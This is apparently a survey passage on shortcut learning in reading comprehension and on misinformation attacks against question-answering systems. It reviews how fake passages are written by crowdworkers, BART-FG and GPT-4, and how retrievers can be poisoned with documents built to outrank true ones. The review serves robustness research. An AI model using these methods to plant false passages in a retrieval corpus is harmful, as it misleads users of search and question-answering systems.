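Researchers can also look for shortcuts by removing information that a task should require. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, replaced either the question or the passage with random material. On one artificial reading task in the bAbI benchmark, a model reached 91% accuracy from the question alone, compared with 93% when it had both the question and the passage. In a test built from children's books, a model guessed missing verbs more accurately without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%).

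SQuAD passed this audit. A reader called QANet had an F1 of 79.1 with both the question and the passage, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton judged the dataset unusually well designed, but their test can't detect word matching, because a model needs both texts to match words between them.

Sen and Saffari's later audit seems to contradict this result, mainly because of how SQuAD 2.0 scores unanswerable questions. Their BERT model scored 49.5 on SQuAD 2.0 with the question removed, but only 22.8 when it saw the question's first word. Returning nothing counts as correct for unanswerable questions, and the model did so more often when it had no question. The 49.5 is therefore poor evidence that BERT can guess real answers without knowing the question.

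In two other tests, Sen and Saffari changed the text or the training labels. Shuffling the sentences of each passage lowered F1 only from 75.6 to 70.5, but most SQuAD questions depend on a single sentence, so a person could also answer many of them from a shuffled paragraph. The result for false labels is stronger evidence of shortcuts. After they replaced 90% of the training answers with random strings from the same passages, BERT still scored 32.1 on answerable questions, down from 78.5. They infer that some of the test questions are trivially easy.

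*BenchMarker* (2026) runs a similar audit on current multiple-choice benchmarks by having three strong language models answer without seeing the question. The results depend heavily on whether the audit counts every such success or considers how the models achieved it, so a high score on partial input isn't proof of a shortcut.

### Moving a model to another dataset

A shortcut that works on one dataset may fail on another. Sen and Saffari trained BERT on each of five datasets and tested it on all five. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 75.6 on its own test set, but 48.7 on Natural Questions, 46.7 on TriviaQA, 41.1 on NewsQA and 20.2 on QuAC, a set of questions from conversations about Wikipedia articles.

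Much of this loss could have ordinary causes, such as differences in answer and passage length. The average answer has three words in SQuAD and fourteen in QuAC, and NewsQA passages are about six times as long as SQuAD's. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, a 2025 study of question answering, measured the loss on new datasets and the reliance on shortcuts separately. A large ELECTRA model had an EM of 89.3 on its own benchmark and between 35.9 and 62.2 on five others, a relative loss of at least 30%. The smallest drop that the model's reliance on a shortcut could explain averaged 3.6% over five shortcuts and was 11.0% for the worst. A poor score on a new dataset is therefore a weak measure of reliance on these shortcuts.

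Sen and Saffari broke down the results of five models by how many words each question shared with its passage. With more overlap, more models correctly answered the answerable questions, but fewer identified the unanswerable ones. A tendency to answer whenever the words match would produce this reversal, while harder vocabulary or longer passages would not.

### The artefact in SQuAD 2.0

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were meant to discourage such shortcuts. Crowdworkers wrote about 50,000 of them to resemble answerable ones, but negation often signaled that a question was unanswerable. Sen and Saffari found that 85% of the training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. In TriviaQA, the shares were 31% and 48%.

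A model can look as if it understands negation when it has only learned to associate negative words with missing answers. When Sen and Saffari changed questions such as "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", the model trained on SQuAD returned the original answer less than 3% of the time. The models trained on the other datasets did so between 48% and 94% of the time. The SQuAD model probably relied on this association.

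Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, used a similar weakness to attack models by altering the passage. They first added ordinary distractors, made much like AddSent's, to passages with answerable questions. The F1 of RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 84.8 to 58.0. The model switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of the questions and to a wrong answer on 8.0%. RoBERTa trained on the original SQuAD, which can't abstain, switched to a wrong answer on 24.5%. Training on unanswerable questions had therefore taught the model to avoid many wrong answers, but not to give the correct one instead. When they made it choose an answer, it scored 75.1 under attack, compared with 70.5 for the model trained on the original SQuAD.

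One attack adds a sentence that nearly repeats the question but puts "not" before an adjective. For a question asking which choice "is typically left independent", the added sentence states that "base64 choice is typically left not independent". This sentence doesn't answer the question, and the true answer is still in the passage. Yet the F1 scores of three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 57 to 61 points, with SpanBERT dropping from 87.3 to 28.6. The models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of all questions.

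Tran and colleagues hypothesise that the models find the sentence that best matches the question and then use only that sentence to decide whether an answer exists. The results fit this hypothesis, but they don't separate the effect of "not" from the effect of closer overlap with the question, because the new sentence keeps almost all of the question's words, while an ordinary distractor changes its names and adjectives.

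### Word overlap in newer models

Pretraining on more text has not removed the dependence on shared words. The NoLiMa benchmark tests this dependence by hiding a relevant sentence in a long text and asking about it in different words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the sentence places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the NoLiMa accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, fell from 30.6% with about 4,000 tokens of text to 4.0% with 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering task, its accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. The tasks differ in more than word overlap, since the NoLiMa example also requires the model to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

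Distractors make NoLiMa even harder. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the true passage in place and found that distractors chosen by a retriever hurt performance more than the same number of random ones. A retriever selects text that resembles the question, and in NoLiMa the true sentence shares few words with the question, so a distractor may well resemble the question more than the true sentence does.

### Why shortcuts explain distractors better than fake passages

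Of the three shortcuts, word matching best explains the effect of AddSent. The added sentence copies much of the question's wording. It also contains a fake answer of the right type, so type matching can't rule it out. A preference for the first sentence can't be responsible, because AddSent puts its sentence at the end of the passage.

Sugawara and colleagues' results on AddSent passages support this account. BiDAF's F1 was 58.2 on questions whose answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, and 35.5 on the rest. When they deleted every other sentence from the passages in the first group, F1 rose to 81.1. BiDAF could get the answer from that sentence, but the rest of the paragraph misled it.

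If a fake version of the Super Bowl paragraph differs from the real one only in the date, unlearning all three shortcuts would not help a reader choose between the two dates. Each shortcut supports the false date as strongly as the true one, and so does careful reading.

Shortcuts can still affect which answer a reader chooses when the two passages differ in more than the date. A reader that relies on word matching will tend to prefer the fake passage if an editor rewrites the sentence to repeat more of the question, and the true passage if the rewriting removes those words. How much a fake passage misleads a reader can therefore depend on how its author changes the wording as well as on which facts are false.

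## How do people and programs write fake passages?

A fake passage must contradict the original on a point that a question might cover and still read like ordinary prose. People can do both because they understand the whole paragraph, but they are slow and expensive. Early programs were cheap to run but used little of the text around each change. One sentence from the SQuAD paragraph on Super Bowl 50 illustrates the differences. It gives the game's date as February 7, 2016 and its location as Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California.

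### Editing by hand

For ContraQA, Pan and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to alter 10,026 SQuAD paragraphs. The workers had to follow five rules:

1. Make at least one more edit than the paragraph has sentences. The Super Bowl paragraph has four sentences, so it needs five edits.
2. Make at least one long edit, which rewrites half a sentence or more.
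3. Contradict the original. A question about the edited detail should have different answers in the two versions. Changing "earn their third Super Bowl title" to "win the Super Bowl" fails this test because the new wording is still true.
4. Change something people would ask about, such as a time, place, purpose or outcome. Turning "Super Bowl L" into "Super Bowl H" is too trivial.
5. Keep the paragraph fluent and realistic, with no commonsense errors. Moving the stadium to "New York City, California" breaks this rule.

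104 workers from five English-speaking countries took part. They spent about five minutes on each paragraph and earned one dollar for it, so the whole set took more than 800 hours and cost about $10,000. Three graduate students in computer science checked the results, and the acceptance rate was 93.75%.

The instructions included a sample fake version of the Super Bowl paragraph. It moves the game to "the Mercedes-Benz Superdome in New Orleans, Louisiana", adds that this was the first Super Bowl played in the United States, and leaves out the date.

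The sample also shows how hard the fifth rule is to follow. The game is now the 48th Super Bowl but still has "golden anniversary" celebrations, and the San Francisco 49ers are champions of the American Football Conference, although they play in the National Football Conference. A football fan would notice these errors immediately. Some of the workers' passages probably contain similar ones.

### Filling gaps with BART-FG

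Pan and colleagues also wanted to know whether a program could produce such passages in bulk. Their generator, BART-FG, edits a sentence in a loop:

1. It finds the grammatical phrases in the sentence with a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, and picks one of them at random. These phrases are complete units such as "Super Bowl 50", while a random run of words might be "Bowl 50".
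2. It replaces the phrase with a gap.
3. BART, a pretrained language model, fills the gap with a different phrase.
4. The program returns to the first step and works on the edited sentence.

To teach BART this task, Pan and colleagues removed phrases from Wikipedia articles and trained the model to restore them. Call the sentences of an article S₁ to S_T, and suppose the gap covers words a to b of sentence S_t. The training example is then:

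Input: S₁, S_{t−1}, S_t with a gap in place of words a to b, S_{t+1}

Output: words a to b of S_t

The article's first sentence gives BART the topic, and the two neighbouring sentences give the local context. If the gap replaced the date in the Super Bowl sentence, the input would also include the paragraph's opening sentence, the sentence about Denver's win and the one about the anniversary. The correct output would be "February 7, 2016". This training needs no human labels, because the removed words are the answer. To write a fake passage, BART-FG uses what it learned in this training to fill the gap with a phrase that fits but differs from the original.

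A replacement phrase doesn't always contradict the original. If BART replaced "Santa Clara, California" with "northern California", the sentence would still be true. The human workers were told to check for this by asking a question about each edit, but the BART-FG loop has no such check.

BART-FG makes its edits one after another so that later ones can fit earlier ones. For example, if it changes "Santa Clara" to "Atlanta" and later removes "California", BART can use the neighboring "Atlanta" to fill the gap with "Georgia". Filling both gaps independently might produce "Atlanta, Nevada".

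In ContraQA's example, BART-FG changes the game's location to "the Bank of America Stadium in Denver, Colorado". The city and state match, but the real Bank of America Stadium is in Charlotte, North Carolina. Editing in sequence therefore helps keep the details in a sentence consistent but doesn't guarantee that they will be.

Pan and colleagues tested BART-FG with one, two or three runs of this loop per sentence. They measured how much text each method changes by dividing the edit distance between the original and fake passages by the length of the original. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

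| Method | Average change relative to original length |
|---|---|
| Human workers | 19% |
| BART-FG, one phrase per sentence | 25% |
| BART-FG, two phrases per sentence | 38% |
| BART-FG, three phrases per sentence | 46% |
| GPT-2, continuing from the first fifth of the paragraph | 54% |

People had to make more edits than there were sentences, yet they changed less text than BART-FG, which made one edit per sentence. A likely reason is that a grammatical phrase can be very long. In the Super Bowl sentence, the verb phrase is everything after "The game", so replacing it would rewrite nearly the whole sentence.

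The GPT-2 method had no original text to follow after the opening, and it often drifted off topic. Its passages changed the most text but contained fewer contradictions. With the language models of 2021, replacing selected phrases was a better way to make a convincing fake than writing a new passage.

### Six kinds of edit

Pan and colleagues sorted the edits in ContraQA into six common kinds. The example of entity replacement comes from BART-FG, and the examples of the other five kinds come from human workers.

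| Kind of edit | Original | Fake version |
|---|---|---|
| Entity replacement | The game took place on February 7, 2016 | The game took place on December 7, 2015 |
| Verb replacement | Boycotts may "force these children to" take dangerous work | Boycotts may "prevent these children from" taking it |
| Added restriction | Tesla worked "every day" | Tesla worked "every day but Sunday" |
| Sentence rephrasing | A study suggests that boycotts can harm the children | The study found no major harm and favoured boycotts |
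| Disrupted order | The former field does one thing and the latter another | "Former" and "latter" change places |
| Consecutive replacements | Eisenhower gave the space programme modest support until Sputnik | Eisenhower ended his support for MK Ultra, with the Cuban missile crisis in place of Sputnik |

Both people and BART-FG often replace entities when writing fake passages. People also commonly rephrase a whole sentence to reverse its meaning, but BART-FG rarely does, because the writer must understand a claim before contradicting it. Pan and colleagues also found that people are better at making several changes that fit together. They cite "every day but Sunday" and the swap of "former" and "latter" as subtle human edits.

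The Eisenhower example is less coherent than they suggest. The edited sentence describes his support as "terminated until" the Cuban missile crisis. That phrase makes little sense, and the crisis took place in 1962, after Eisenhower had left office. People can plan a series of edits, but on an unfamiliar subject they make mistakes that an informed reader would catch.

A program that only swaps names, dates and numbers can't make most of these edits. It can't reverse a verb, exchange "former" and "latter", or change the answer to a question such as "Why did the league suspend the tradition?" if the answer contains no name, date or number.

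### Replacing only the answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a simpler method, which starts from the question. An example consists of a question q, an answer a and a passage c that contains the answer. The program replaces a with a new answer a′ everywhere in the passage:

(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′)

Text-analysis software first finds questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and links each answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The program discards all other questions, then chooses a new answer under one of four policies.

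The table shows these policies applied to a question about which city hosted Super Bowl 50. The replacements for Santa Clara are illustrations, but the ratings come from people who judged, for each row, 80 to 100 passages from Natural Questions, the set of Google searches.

| Policy | Source of the new answer | End of the sentence | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | A random place that answers another question in the dataset | at St. Ives, California | 84% | 82% |
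| Different type | An answer from the dataset that is not a place | at 42, California | 16% | Not rated |
| Popularity | A place in Wikidata with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | at Paris, California | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Another name for the same place in Wikidata | at the City of Santa Clara, California | 86% | 80% |
| No change | None | at Santa Clara, California | 98% | 91% |

Only the same-type and popularity policies produce fake passages in the ordinary sense. Substituting an alias leaves the passage true, so it tests, as a control, whether a change of wording alone affects a model's answers. Substituting an answer of a different type usually produces nonsense, which tests whether a model can detect the error.

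For the fluency rating, annotators judged only whether the new answer fitted the sentence grammatically, so an implausible answer could still pass. In one altered passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven, and the sentence is still grammatical. "St. Ives, California" would also pass, although ContraQA's workers were told to avoid this kind of mistake, such as "New York City, California".

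To check correctness, Longpre and colleagues had annotators highlight the answer to the question in each passage. The annotators did not choose the new answer in 18% of the same-type passages, compared with 9% of unaltered passages where they did not choose the original answer. A model that fails to return the new answer may therefore sometimes be responding as a person would.

With about 90 passages per row, a rating of 84% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the same-type and alias policies are too close to rank. The popularity policy's 98% for fluency stands out. Longpre and colleagues used this policy in their experiments only for answers that name a person. If the rated passages were also about people, that could explain the high score, since one personal name usually fits a sentence as well as another.

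The method takes little effort and the researcher knows exactly what has changed, but it works only for certain types of answer. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied it to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They left 35% of the development questions in Natural Questions and 51% of those in TriviaQA unaltered because the answer was not one of the five types.

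### Rewriting with language models

Hong and colleagues also identified three faults in the passages that answer substitution does produce:

- **Mismatched context.** A passage about Victoria's Secret originally names Roy Raymond and his wife Gaye Raymond as the founders. After the substitution, the founders are "Patrick Denham, and his wife Gaye Raymond".
- **Only one kind of falsehood.** The program always removes the old answer and inserts a new one. It never denies a claim or adds a competing answer.
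- **Accidental synonyms.** The program may replace "Samuel Clemens" with "Mark Twain", who is the same person.

In the MacNoise dataset, language models rewrite the whole passage to avoid these faults. GPT-4 wrote the passages for evaluation, and the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo wrote those for training. The prompt describes the model as a "novel writing AI" and includes the question, the passage and the correct answer. The new passage must still be relevant to the question, have a similar length and omit the original answer. If the model can't remove that answer, it must rewrite the text so that the answer no longer follows from it. Suggested methods include replacing an entity, negating a sentence or rewriting the passage more broadly.

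Hong and colleagues then examined the altered passages for 64 questions by hand. Of the answer substitutions, 27.5% clashed with their context, compared with none of GPT-4's rewrites. The GPT-4 passages were about 16% longer on average and fell into four groups:

| What GPT-4 did | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Changed the answer and made small edits around it | 45.2% |
| Replaced the answer with another that fits the context | 24.0% |
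| Rewrote most of the passage | 21.9% |
| Changed the answer and added supporting sentences | 8.9% |

The Victoria's Secret passage belongs to the first group. GPT-4 changed the founder's name to John Thompson and his wife's to Gaye Thompson, and it referred to the couple as "the Thompsons" later in the text. BART-FG was meant to achieve this kind of consistency through a sequence of edits, but GPT-4 rewrites the passage as a whole.

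A fluent rewrite may accidentally be true. For the question of when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, the reference answer is 1995. Answer substitution produced the absurd "between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season". GPT-4 instead accurately described the 2020 season, in which the Bills won 13 games, lost 3 and took their first division title since 1995. MacNoise labels this passage as false, but for anyone asking in 2021, it would have been more accurate than the original.

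Writing style may also reveal which passages in MacNoise are fake. The prompt requires each rewrite to be "in a completely different style than the original document". The unaltered passages come from Wikipedia, so a program could learn to tell the two groups apart by style without checking any facts.

The MacNoise passages would also be hard to recreate from the prompt alone. OpenAI's models changed after Hong and colleagues finished the Natural Questions passages, so they added three good examples to the prompt for TriviaQA to keep the quality consistent.

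Later work gives the language model more specific instructions. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) used GPT-4o-mini in three steps. The model first classifies the original answer as one of the five types that Longpre and colleagues used. It then proposes an alternative of the same type that is similar in scale, category or context. For Santa Clara, it might propose San Jose, which is also in the Bay Area. Finally, it rewrites the passage with as few changes as possible. Each candidate passage took about three seconds to generate, compared with five minutes for a ContraQA worker.

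Kehelella and Dutta wanted these passages for training a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher, so they kept only those that changed the teacher's answer in the intended way. Their filter uses the teacher's loss on the new answer, which is low when the teacher gives that answer a high probability:

score = (loss with the passage ÷ loss without the passage) ÷ (F1 between the teacher's answer and the new answer + a small constant)

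Lower scores are better, and the usual cut-off was 0.3. Suppose the altered passage lowers the loss on "San Jose" from 4.0 to 0.4 and the teacher answers "San Jose". The score is then about 0.1, and the program keeps the passage. If the teacher answers "Santa Clara", F1 is 0, the score becomes very large and the program discards the passage. This filter is sensible for training data, but in a test of how often fake passages succeed, it would inflate the success rate by removing passages that failed to produce the intended answer from the teacher.

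For other recent datasets, researchers prompt models to write contradictions that are less obvious than a swapped name. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of question answering over business documents, the model must change key facts such as numbers, dates or conclusions and then list each conflict it has created. Researchers can use this list as a record of the changes, although the same model wrote it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) rules out simple "not" negations and has the model write plausible rebuttals, for example by modifying a finding or citing a different methodological outcome. This is close to the sentence rephrasing typical of people in ContraQA.

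By late 2026, at least one benchmark, *FutureBench* (2026), made little use of substitution. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 96.8% of its false passages directly as fluent accounts of a wrong answer. Another 2.3% have changed numbers, and only 0.9% have swapped entities. The same model also wrote the true passages and a third set with no answer. All three sets have similar lengths and a common news style, which largely removes the stylistic clue found in MacNoise. A program checks that each false passage contains the planted answer and not the correct one. This catches many errors, but a passage can mention an answer without supporting it, so the meaning of the passages is also checked separately.

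### When there is nothing to replace

A rule that changes numbers can't alter a passage with no numbers in it. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measures how often rules fail to change passages in a small retrieval-augmented system. The system retrieved three passages per question, mostly from the evidence sentences in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. One rule swapped entities from a fixed list, such as Paris for Madrid. Another changed numbers, and a third inserted a negation such as "never". Fasolino set each rule to alter one, two or three passages and recorded how many it actually changed.

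| Rule | Altered the one requested | Altered both requested | Altered all three requested | Average number altered when asked for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 52% | 40% | 29% | 1.59 |
| Number swap | 41% | 18% | 6% | 1.31 |
| Negation | 57% | 44% | 37% | 1.92 |

The number swap altered all three passages in only 6% of cases, because most evidence sentences had no number it could change. The negation rule worked most often because it needs only a suitable verb, such as "was".

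These gaps make it unreliable to compare the rules by the number of edits requested. If number swaps cause fewer wrong answers than negations, false numbers may mislead models less, or fewer passages may have contained them. Fasolino ranked the rules in an earlier version of the work but withdrew the ranking for this reason. Comparing only the cases in which all three edits succeeded didn't help, because entity and number swaps had no such questions in common, and entity swaps and negations had only five.

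The earlier version also had a mistake in its baseline. The program converted a requested share p of the three passages into a whole number m with this formula:

m = max(1, ⌊3p⌋), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The formula gives 1 even when p is 0, so the test that was meant to be clean required one altered passage. Some of the system's answers in that test placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid.

The 6% figure is specific to this setup, which used 37 distinct questions, a fixed list of substitutions and very short passages. A full SQuAD paragraph is more likely to contain a number, but substitution often fails on longer passages too. Hong and colleagues tried to substitute answers in 1,280 retrieved Natural Questions passages and found a replaceable answer in only 48%. When they set the program to alter each of those passages with a probability of 75%, it changed 35% of the full set. They named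 their test conditions after the share of passages actually altered, so their figures don't overstate the amount of false text.

In ContraQA, human workers and BART-FG started from the same paragraphs, but the workers changed 19% of the text on average, while BART-FG changed 46% when it replaced three phrases per sentence. A passage with more changes is more likely to contain a false answer to any given question. Differences in how often the two kinds of passage mislead a model therefore reflect the amount of editing as well as its quality.

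## How much accuracy do fake passages cost models and people?

In the 2021 version of ContraQA, adding four fake copies of the real passage beside it lowered RoBERTa-large's exact-match (EM) score from 87.25 to 61.34. Adding four unrelated passages instead lowered it only to 80.01, so most of the drop came from the fakes' content. People were also less accurate when answering from a mixture of real and fake passages, and on the only test that allows a comparison, their accuracy fell more than the model's.

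### Separating false text from extra text

Pan and colleagues trained four readers on SQuAD and tested each in three conditions. In the first, the reader saw only the real passage. In the second, it also saw four paragraphs chosen at random from elsewhere in the dataset. In the third, it saw the real passage and four fakes, one by a crowdworker and three by BART-FG. The EM scores were:

| Reader | Real passage alone | Plus four unrelated passages | Plus four fake passages |
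|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 80.94 | 76.59 | 57.54 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.01 | 76.78 | 60.95 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.25 | 80.01 | 61.34 |
| SpanBERT | 84.49 | 75.30 | 59.31 |

The middle condition adds unrelated text as a control, because any added passage, true or false, is another chance for a wrong span to get the highest score. The difference between the last two columns is the further drop caused by the fakes, which is 18.7 points for RoBERTa-large. Averaged over the four readers, fake passages lower accuracy by 24.6 points, compared with 7.3 for unrelated text.

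A weakness of the control is that random paragraphs differ from the fakes in subject as well as in truth. A paragraph on Melbourne's climate is easy to reject when the question is about a football game. A stricter control would add true passages about the same game that don't answer the question. Without it, some of the 18.7 points may come from confusion among similar texts rather than from the contradiction itself.

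The F1 scores may be a second reason for caution. RoBERTa-large's F1 was 4.8 points above its EM with unrelated passages and 10.0 points above with fakes, so more of its answers were partly right by word count when it read fakes. Some of these would be false answers that share a word with the true one, and others could be true answers whose wording an editor had changed. The fakes lowered RoBERTa-large's F1 by 13.5 points more than the unrelated passages did.

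Pan and colleagues also report the losses as percentages, and these are too high. They give a relative drop of 42.24% for RoBERTa-large, which comes from dividing by the lower score:

(87.25 − 61.34) / 61.34 = 42.24%

A relative drop normally has the starting score as its base:

(87.25 − 61.34) / 87.25 = 29.70%

Calculated this way, the four readers lost between 28.3% and 29.8% of their clean scores, rather than the 40% to 42% reported in the paper. The paper's 9.4% for unrelated passages contains the same error and should be 8.6%. The contrast between the two conditions remains after the correction, but comparisons between ContraQA and other experiments should use the smaller figures.

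### How the loss grows with each copy

Pan and colleagues compared ways of writing fakes by giving RoBERTa-large the real passage and one to four fakes made by a single method. Each paragraph had only one human-written fake, so the row for human-written fakes has a single score.

| Added passages | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 84.97 | 83.08 | 81.32 | 80.01 |
| GPT-2, continuing from the opening | 83.03 | 81.46 | 80.46 | 79.73 |
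| BART-FG, one phrase per sentence | 81.40 | 78.37 | 75.84 | 74.27 |
| BART-FG, two phrases per sentence | 78.85 | 74.13 | 71.07 | 68.86 |
| BART-FG, three phrases per sentence | 77.51 | 72.20 | 68.68 | 66.64 |
| Human-written | 72.02 | | | |

One human-written fake lowered accuracy about as much as two of BART-FG's most heavily edited ones, although the crowdworkers had changed less than half as much text. The human-written fake lowered accuracy by 13.0 points compared with one unrelated passage. GPT-2's passages, which often drifted off topic, hardly lowered accuracy more than unrelated text did, and the difference with four passages was 0.3 points.

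Each additional copy from BART-FG did less harm than the one before. With three phrases replaced per sentence, the second copy lowered the score by 5.3 points, the third by 3.5 and the fourth by 2.0. One likely reason is that once one copy has misled the question-answering model on a question, another copy with a false answer to the same question can't lower the score further.

A model's average accuracy may fall only modestly even if it can't tell real passages from fake ones. A model that picks at random between a real and a fake passage whenever they disagree gets half of those questions wrong. Human-written fakes lowered RoBERTa-large's score by 15% compared with unrelated passages, which is what random choice would produce if 30% of the fakes contained a false answer to the question asked. If the true share was higher, the model did better than chance. The average score can't distinguish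 between these cases because it also includes questions on which the fake is harmless.

### Fakes in a collection of a million passages

The 2021 test gives every fake to the reader, but on the web a fake first has to appear in the search results. In the final version of their work, *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2023), Pan, Chen and colleagues added fakes to a collection of about a million passages and let a retriever choose which ones the reader would see. One attack used the crowdworkers' passages. Others used passages made by entity substitution, which replaces names, places, dates and numbers, or by constituency substitution, which replaces grammatical phrases as BART-FG does. A further attack made changes that targeted the answers to the test questions.

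The table gives the exact-match (EM) scores of DeBERTa-V3, a stronger reader than those in the first version. The model received passages retrieved with BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the question words they contain and gives rare words more weight.

| Fakes in the collection | EM | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.30 | | |
| Human-written | 58.16 | 4.14 | 7% |
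| Phrases replaced | 50.88 | 11.42 | 18% |
| Entities replaced | 48.74 | 13.56 | 22% |
| Answers targeted | 29.52 | 32.78 | 53% |

The clean score is already low because BM25 often fails to find the right passage, as with DrQA. The lower rows show further drops from that score.

Human-written fakes seem to do the least harm here, although one of them did more harm than any single machine-written fake in the earlier test. A likely explanation is that a program can produce far more fakes than crowdworkers can, and the earlier test showed how much the total matters. In a large collection, more fakes make it more likely that at least one reaches the reader with a false answer, and they also compete with the real passage for the few places in the search results. The table therefore ranks whole attacks, and we can't tell much from it about how convincing a single passage is.

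The targeted attack is the most informative about deception. The other attacks don't target a particular question, so a fake may leave the relevant fact unchanged. An attacker who wants people to believe a false answer would probably change that fact deliberately. Under the targeted attack, DeBERTa-V3 kept 47% of its clean score. Choosing at random between one true and one false answer would keep half, but the similarity could be a coincidence because the result also depends on how many copies the retriever returns.

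Passages written by large language models can do even more damage. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), by several of the same researchers, tested systems of this kind on such passages, some deliberately false and others containing unintended errors. Performance fell by up to 87%, but this is the worst case, not an average, so it shouldn't be ranked with the scores above.

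### Why a better retriever lost more

Pan and colleagues also recorded how often the real and fake passages appeared in the search results, and they repeated the experiment with ColBERT-V2. This retriever turns each word of the question and passage into a vector that reflects its context, then adds up the best match for each question word, so it can find relevant passages that use different words from the question. ColBERT-V2 is a better retriever than BM25, but accuracy fell further with it when the fakes were in the collection.

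A better retriever can lose more accuracy to fake passages because it starts with more correct answers, and the same skill that finds real passages also finds fake ones. Both retrievers measure only relevance, and a fake copy of the Super Bowl paragraph is as relevant to a question about the game as the original. When BM25 misses the real paragraph, it often misses the copies as well. The system already got that question wrong in the clean collection, so the fakes can't lower its score any further. When ColBERT-V2 finds the real paragraph, it tends to find the copies too, and they can mislead the system on a question it used to answer correctly.

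More recent retrievers are built from large language models but seem to retain little of their factual knowledge. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, gave models the beginning of a text and four continuations, one true and three with a small false change, such as "Wireless Bill" in place of "Telegraph Bill". A random choice would be right 25% of the time. The original language models favoured the true continuation about 60% to 70% of the time, but most retrievers made from them did so only 25% to 35% of the time. The retrievers were trained to place related texts close together, and a true sentence and its altered copy are very closely related.

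Models can choose a fake passage over a true one when the true one is worded unusually and the fake stays close to the expected wording. Wu, Zeng and Ding had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the true continuations so that they kept their meaning but resembled the opening text as little as possible. On questions that one retriever and one reranker (a model that re-sorts search results) had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell to about 30%.

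Someone who writes a false passage for the retriever has an even greater advantage. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) began a document with two mentions of the name in the question, followed by a sentence about it and then a sentence with a false answer. The competing document contained the true answer among eight unrelated sentences. The retrievers ranked the false document higher in every case. In a related test, the document designed to attract the retriever contained no answer, yet ColBERT-V2 ranked the one with the true answer higher in only 7.6% of 250 pairs. These pairs are extreme, since few genuine pages surround their one relevant sentence with text on another subject. The results therefore show how badly an attacker can mislead a retriever, not how often it fails in ordinary use.

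*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer, such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and the same sentence with "Bulgaria". All eight tended to rank the sentence with the usual answer higher, although a retriever that scored only relevance would favor neither. The share of pairs in which they did so ranged from 62.5% for DPR, a model from 2020, to 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

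This result is compatible with the near-random results in *Fact or Facsimile?* because the two experiments tested different facts. Avigad and colleagues used only one-word answers and only facts for which the retriever's underlying network already gave the usual answer a higher probability than the alternative. The 94.6% is therefore the rate for facts the model had already learned. *Fact or Facsimile?* applied neither restriction, offered three false options instead of one, and changed verbs and references as well as names.

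Even for known facts, the preference is a poor substitute for checking a passage. In a second test, each pair had one sentence that answered the question with the less expected name and one that contained the expected name but stated a different fact. For a question about citizenship, the pair could be "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" and "Mukul Roy died in India". Qwen3-Embedding-8B preferred the sentence with the expected name in 65.0% of pairs, so it gave more weight to the name than to what the sentence stated about it. Such a retriever would help keep out a fake version of a famous fact, but it would also tend to keep out a true report that the fact had changed.

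### Correct answers from false passages

Under entity and phrase replacement, an extractive reader's EM stayed close to the rate at which the retriever finds the real passage, or rose above it. One would expect EM to be well below that rate, because the reader can return the right answer only if at least one of its passages contains it, and even then it sometimes makes mistakes.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the real passage reaches the reader for 50 of 100 questions, and the reader answers 87% of questions correctly when it has that passage. It can get about 44 correct answers from real passages. If it answers 50 questions correctly, about six of those answers came from somewhere else. A few may have come from other genuine pages, since a collection of a million passages can state the same fact more than once. The more obvious source is the fakes, which are copies of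 the text that contained the answer.

Many fake passages probably still contain the original answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted the answers in SQuAD's development set by type. Dates and other numbers make up 19.8%, and names of people, places and other things make up 32.6%. The remaining 47.6% are phrases such as "property damage", "second-largest" or "returned to Earth". A program that replaces only names, dates and numbers would leave most of these phrases unchanged. Even when the answer is a name, the program may change a different name in the paragraph.

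A program that replaces phrases can replace the other answers too, but it often misses them. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 77.3% of correct answers are complete grammatical phrases, which are what the program replaces. But each sentence contains many phrases, and the program chooses among them without access to the questions.

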